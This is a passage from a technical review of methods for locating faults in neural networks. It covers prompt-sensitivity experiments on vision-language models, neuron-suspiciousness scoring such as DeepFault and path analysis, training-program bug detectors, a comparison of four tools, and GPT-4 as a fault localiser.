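Errors alone can sometimes help to distinguish the effects of a model's different parts, because only the language model receives the question. If a researcher keeps the image the same and changes the question, the encoder and connector produce the same output, so any change in the answer must come from the language model.

A study of illusory faces from March 2026 makes this comparison possible. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, showed models 400 pictures of things that look like faces, such as patterns in wood. People had judged that these faces looked like animals, cartoons or something else that wasn't human. The models had to choose between "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". They also saw three controls made from each photograph. With each option described as a kind of face, the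 models answered "human" for these percentages of pictures:

| | Illusory face | Part of the background | Face with its tiles shuffled | Plain patch of the average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 |

On the illusory faces alone, the two models seem to make the same mistake about equally often. The controls show that LLaVA-1.5's answer depends largely on the arrangement of the face, while Qwen2-VL's doesn't. Qwen2-VL gives the same answer when there is no face to detect, so its excess reports of human faces are, by themselves, weak evidence of overactive face units like those in Topo-Omni.

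When Chen and colleagues listed the five options without describing them as faces, Qwen2-VL never answered "human" for a plain patch. The jump from 0% to 100% when the options are described as faces must therefore arise in its language model. But Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20 plain patches when it was simply asked to describe them, so its encoder's representation of a blank image may also suggest people.

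The prompt's wording also changed the apparent fault in LLaVA-1.5. When the prompt said that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, the model answered "human" for 96.2% of the illusory faces, 99.5% of the backgrounds and every plain patch. An investigator who used only that prompt would conclude that the model's answers did not depend on faces, although they clearly did under the earlier wording.

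## Software tools that rank suspicious neurons and layers

Programmers have a similar problem when a program passes some of its tests and fails others. *Spectrum-based fault localisation*, a common technique for finding the bug, records which parts of the program run during each test. Parts that often run in failed tests and rarely in passed ones get a high *suspiciousness* score, and the programmer inspects them first. Software researchers have applied this idea to the neurons of trained networks. They have also built tools that look for mistakes in the code that defines and trains a network.

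### Scoring neurons by failed cases

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, described a tool that scores the neurons in a network's hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron's activation is a number, so DeepFault counts a neuron as active when its activation is above a threshold. It takes one class of picture at a time and counts how often each neuron was active when the network was right and when it was wrong. One formula for turning these counts into a score is the *Ochiai score*:

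score = failures with the neuron active / √(all failures × all cases with the neuron active)

Suppose a network sees 100 images of the digit 7, misreads 20 and reads 80 correctly. Two of its neurons might score as follows:

| | Active in failures (of 20) | Active in successes (of 80) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 18 | 10 | 18 / √(20 × 28) = 0.76 |
| Neuron B | 18 | 70 | 18 / √(20 × 88) = 0.43 |

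Both neurons are active in 90% of the failures. But B is also active in most of the successes, so its activity is only weakly related to whether the network is right. A is active for only 28 images, and the network misclassifies 18 of them.

### Sound neurons with high scores

The score measures how closely a neuron's activity correlates with failure, which doesn't establish where the fault is. Suppose A is badly trained and neuron C, in the next layer, gets most of its input from A. C's weights are fine, but it becomes active in the same 28 images, so it also scores 0.76. DeepFault breaks ties in favour of deeper layers, on the grounds that they represent more meaningful features, so it would rank C above A.

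C can even score higher than A. If C responds only when A is strongly active, and A's strongest responses are the ones that cause errors, C might be active in the same 18 failures but only 4 successes, giving it a score of 18 / √(20 × 22) = 0.86. Silencing C on the misread images might also correct them, so that test wouldn't rule C out either.

Ordinary programs have this problem too, because a correct line that always runs after a faulty one gets the same score. A programmer can usually read the line and see that it is correct, but nobody can tell from C's weights alone whether they are right.

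A neuron may also score highly because it detects whatever makes an image difficult. For example, some people write a 7 with a bar through it. If the training data contained few such sevens, the network may misclassify them, and a neuron that correctly detects the bar will be active in most of the failures.

The score can also miss a faulty neuron that stays inactive when it should activate. A neuron that is active in 70 of the successes but only 2 of the failures scores 2 / √(20 × 72) = 0.05, which would put it near the bottom of the list even if its inactivity caused the errors.

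### An evaluation without a known fault

Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on three networks trained on handwritten digits and three trained on CIFAR-10, without damaging any of them. They picked the most suspicious neurons in each network, then slightly altered correctly classified images to make those neurons more active. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on images altered to make randomly chosen neurons more active.

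In one digit-recognition network, exciting the ten neurons with the highest Ochiai scores reduced accuracy to 20%, compared with 75% for ten random neurons. In one CIFAR-10 network the figures were 16% and 79%, but in another CIFAR-10 network they were 88% and 91%. The random neurons were distributed similarly across layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the larger gaps.

Eniser and colleagues concluded that the suspicious neurons' weights were insufficiently trained. The experiment shows that exciting these neurons can cause errors, but so can exciting non-faulty neurons, such as the face units in Topo-Omni. None of the six research questions in the DeepFault study involved a network with a known fault, so its results don't show how often the tool finds one.

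The results also depended on the formula. In one CIFAR-10 network, the D* formula placed most of the suspicious neurons in the early hidden layers, while the Tarantula formula did not. An engineer could therefore start debugging at opposite ends of the network, depending on the formula.

### Ranking paths instead of single neurons

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that scoring neurons separately overlooks how a fault in one neuron affects the others along its path. Their method first finds the neurons that contributed most to each answer. It starts from the score of the chosen answer and works backwards, dividing each neuron's *relevance* among the neurons that fed it:

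*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*x*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ) *R*ₖ

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j*, *w*ⱼₖ is its weight to neuron *k* in the next layer, and *R*ₖ is the relevance of *k*. If *k* has a relevance of 10 and three neurons supply 60%, 30% and 10% of its input, they receive relevances of 6, 3 and 1.

In each layer, the method keeps the smallest group of neurons whose combined relevance exceeds 70% of the answer's score. With the numbers above, it would keep the neurons with 6 and 3. It then calculates suspiciousness scores for these *critical* neurons and links the most suspicious ones in successive layers into a path.

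This removes some neurons that were active but had little influence on the answer. It doesn't distinguish A from C, since both contributed to the errors. The method also selects suspicious neurons in every layer, so a path shows how a fault may have spread but not where it began.

The paper reports a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for the path method and 89.90% for DeepFault. These are averages from tests on synthetic images, which the researchers made to activate the suspected neurons and cause errors, rather than from tests on known faults. The digit networks had only 20 to 30 neurons in each layer, and when the researchers flagged ten per layer, every method scored above 99.9%.

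The choice of formula affected the scores far more than the choice of method. With ten suspicious neurons per layer in one CIFAR-10 network, the path method scored 99.93% using Tarantula and 5.49% using Ochiai. The path method also changed the digit images 1.6 to 2 times as much as DeepFault did on average, which may have made errors easier to produce. Hashemifar and colleagues found that DeepFault's images were of higher quality.

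### Mistakes in the program

A network can also fail because of a mistake in the program that creates it. For example, the *learning rate* controls how far training moves the weights at each step. If it is far too high, every weight in the network may be wrong, and no particular neuron is at fault. The programmer needs to lower the learning rate and train the network again.

Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, built a tool for faults of this kind. It monitors the weights, activations and errors while the network trains, and looks for three sorts of problem:

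- *A wrong learning rate.* The average and spread of the weights should keep changing during training. If they stay constant, the learning rate may be wrong.
- *Bad input data.* Impossible values in the first layer, or an average output that is often zero, suggest that the programmer did not prepare the data properly.
- *A wrong activation or loss function.* An activation function turns a neuron's total input into its output, and a loss function measures the network's error. If the loss starts rising during training, one of them may be unsuitable.

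In one program from the help site Stack Overflow, a two-layer network wasn't learning because its author had chosen the wrong loss function and left out both activation functions. The tool DeepLocalize stopped the training after 0.14 seconds and reported a problem in the second layer, at the stage when training adjusts the weights. That was where the symptom first appeared, but the loss function is set on a different line of the program, so the programmer still had to work out the cause.

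Wardat and colleagues tested the tool on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It flagged 34 as faulty and located the fault in 21. The best of the built-in checks in Keras, a software library for building neural networks, flagged 32 but located no faults.

DeepLocalize needs the program and the training data, so it can't help an engineer who has only a finished model and a list of the images it misclassifies. It also doesn't examine which categories the network gets wrong.

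### Four tools and 22 faulty programs

In December 2024, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, published an independent comparison of four such tools:

- *DeepDiagnosis* extends DeepLocalize with more symptoms and suggested repairs.
- *UMLAUT* combines monitoring during training with checks of the program's settings.
- *Neuralint* applies 23 rules to the program without training the network.
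- *DeepFD* uses classifiers that have learned, from programs with planted mistakes, to recognise five types of fault in the record of a training run.

The researchers ran the tools on 22 faulty programs. They had injected one mistake into each of 13 programs that read digits, classified pictures or sorted news stories. The other nine contained real faults from Stack Overflow, the only ones in a collection of 58 that had proved reliably reproducible.

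For each program, the researchers compared the types of fault that a tool reported with the types that the known repair corrected. *Recall* is the share of the true faults that the tool reported, and *precision* is the share of its reports that were true. One program had four faults, for example, and DeepFD reported three, of which two were right. Its recall was 2/4 = 0.50 and its precision 2/3 = 0.67. The averages were:

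| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 |

On the real faults, the best tool, DeepFD, had a recall of 0.30, and no other tool's recall exceeded 0.08. DeepFD had an advantage because its developers had chosen which faults it should detect partly by looking at the collection these programs came from. When an activation function is wrong, DeepFD doesn't name the layer it is in.

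The tools' own developers had reported much better results. DeepDiagnosis, for instance, had identified 87% of the faulty programs in one collection and 68% in another.

All the tools gave stable results. UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis produced the same output in 20 runs, even though training involves randomness. Neuralint doesn't train the network, and DeepFD bases each diagnosis on 20 training runs. But stable results can still be wrong. For 20 of the 22 programs, UMLAUT recommended the softmax activation function for the last layer, and in 73% of those cases the layer already used it. Humbatova and colleagues removed these misleading suggestions before calculating the scores.

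### Several repairs for the same fault

Humbatova and colleagues suspected that some of the "wrong" answers would also have repaired the network. To find out, they searched for other repairs by a method called *neutrality analysis*:

1. Start with the faulty program and make many copies, each with one setting changed. A copy might have a different activation function, ten times the learning rate or one layer fewer.
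2. Train and test each copy ten times, and average the results.
3. Count a copy as an alternative repair if it does at least as well as the known repair.
4. Take the five best copies that do no worse than the program they came from, and change one more setting in each. Continue for up to 48 hours.

The search found an average of 69 alternative repairs for each injected fault and 28 for each real one, but the counts varied widely. Three digit-reading programs account for 701 of the 899 alternative repairs for injected faults, and the search found none for four of the 22 programs.

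The researchers had injected a wrong activation function into one of the news-sorting programs. Neuralint reported a wrong loss function instead, which had counted as a miss. But changing only the loss function repaired the program just as well, presumably because the two functions have to match, so the programmer can change either one.

When the researchers accepted any of the repairs as a correct answer, DeepFD's recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61 and Neuralint's from 0.22 to 0.39. UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis improved only slightly, to 0.25 and 0.20. Some of the improvement may arise because even random suggestions are more likely to be right when more answers count as correct.

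The same thing can happen with neurons. Suppose that neuron A outputs 4 for some sevens when it should output 1, and that the next layer multiplies this by 0.5 and adds it to the score for the digit 1. The network then misreads those sevens because "1" beats "7" by one point. At least three changes would correct them:

| Repair | Change in the scores | Lead of "7" over "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain A so that it outputs 1 | "1" loses 1.5 | 0.5 |
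| Reduce the next layer's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 | "1" loses 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Add a constant to the score for "7" | "7" gains 1.5 | 0.5 |

All three repairs fix the misread sevens, so those images can't show which repair is right. Other images might, since adding 1.5 to the score for "7", for instance, could make the network misread ones as sevens. But if two repairs do equally well on every available test, the errors give no reason to locate the fault in one place rather than the other.

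When nobody has damaged a model, an engineer can define its fault only by what would repair it. More than one location may then count as faulty, just as editing any of several layers of a language model can change the same fact.

### Newer tools

Several of the same researchers tested GPT-4 on the 22 programs in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, June 2025). They gave it the code, a description of the task and a general hint about what can go wrong. Its recall was 0.84 and its precision 0.39, or 0.91 and 0.46 when alternative repairs counted. It identified every injected fault, but its recall on real faults was only 0.62 (0.79 with alternative repairs).

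GPT-4 gave 6.5 suggestions per program on average, so a programmer would still have to rule out several. Its answers varied between runs, and in one run it repeated the same suggestions until the output reached its length limit. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores may understate what current models can do. But GPT-4 may have seen the Stack Overflow posts, and perhaps their solutions, in training.

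The study also gives some reason to doubt that repair depends on finding the fault first. When Kim and colleagues told GPT models which settings were faulty before asking for a repair, the results were largely unchanged. Trying settings at random often did better than AutoTrainer, which diagnoses a training problem and then applies a matching remedy.

GPT-4's scores are for locating mistakes in programs, so they can't be compared with DeepFault's results for neurons. Kim and colleagues left out faults planted after training, such as deleted layers or noisy weights, because these aren't based on the mistakes programmers make. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well a tool would locate the lesions that researchers plant in trained networks.

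Other recent work concerns the weights and neurons of trained models. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes an earlier method that looks for weights that strongly influence both the network's output and its errors. To keep the search short, the method considers only weights connected to the last layer, so it will attribute a fault in an early layer to the last one. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) presents a method that ranks whole layers by their contribution to a fault and then ranks the neurons within the most suspicious layers. This method requires a clean model as well as the faulty one.

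*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) sets out five checks for neurons that a tool has linked to *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models sometimes make. They would be useful for other suspicious neurons too:

- *Correlated neurons.* Do more than about 30% of the flagged neurons have a close match outside the group?
- *Different samples.* Does the tool flag much the same neurons when it uses a different sample of the data?
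- *Different methods.* Do two ways of ranking the neurons agree on at least half of them?
- *Random neurons.* Does silencing the flagged neurons, or doubling their activity, have more effect than doing the same to random neurons in the same layers?
- *Other data and models.* Does the tool flag any of the same neurons on another dataset or in another model?

For the check with different samples, the paper divides the number of neurons that two lists share by the number that appear in either list, and treats an average below 0.7 as a warning. If two lists of ten share eight neurons, the result is 8/12 = 0.67, just below the threshold. The check for correlated neurons would help with the misread sevens if a tool flagged only one of A and C. The engineer would see from their nearly identical activity that the tool might have picked the wrong one.
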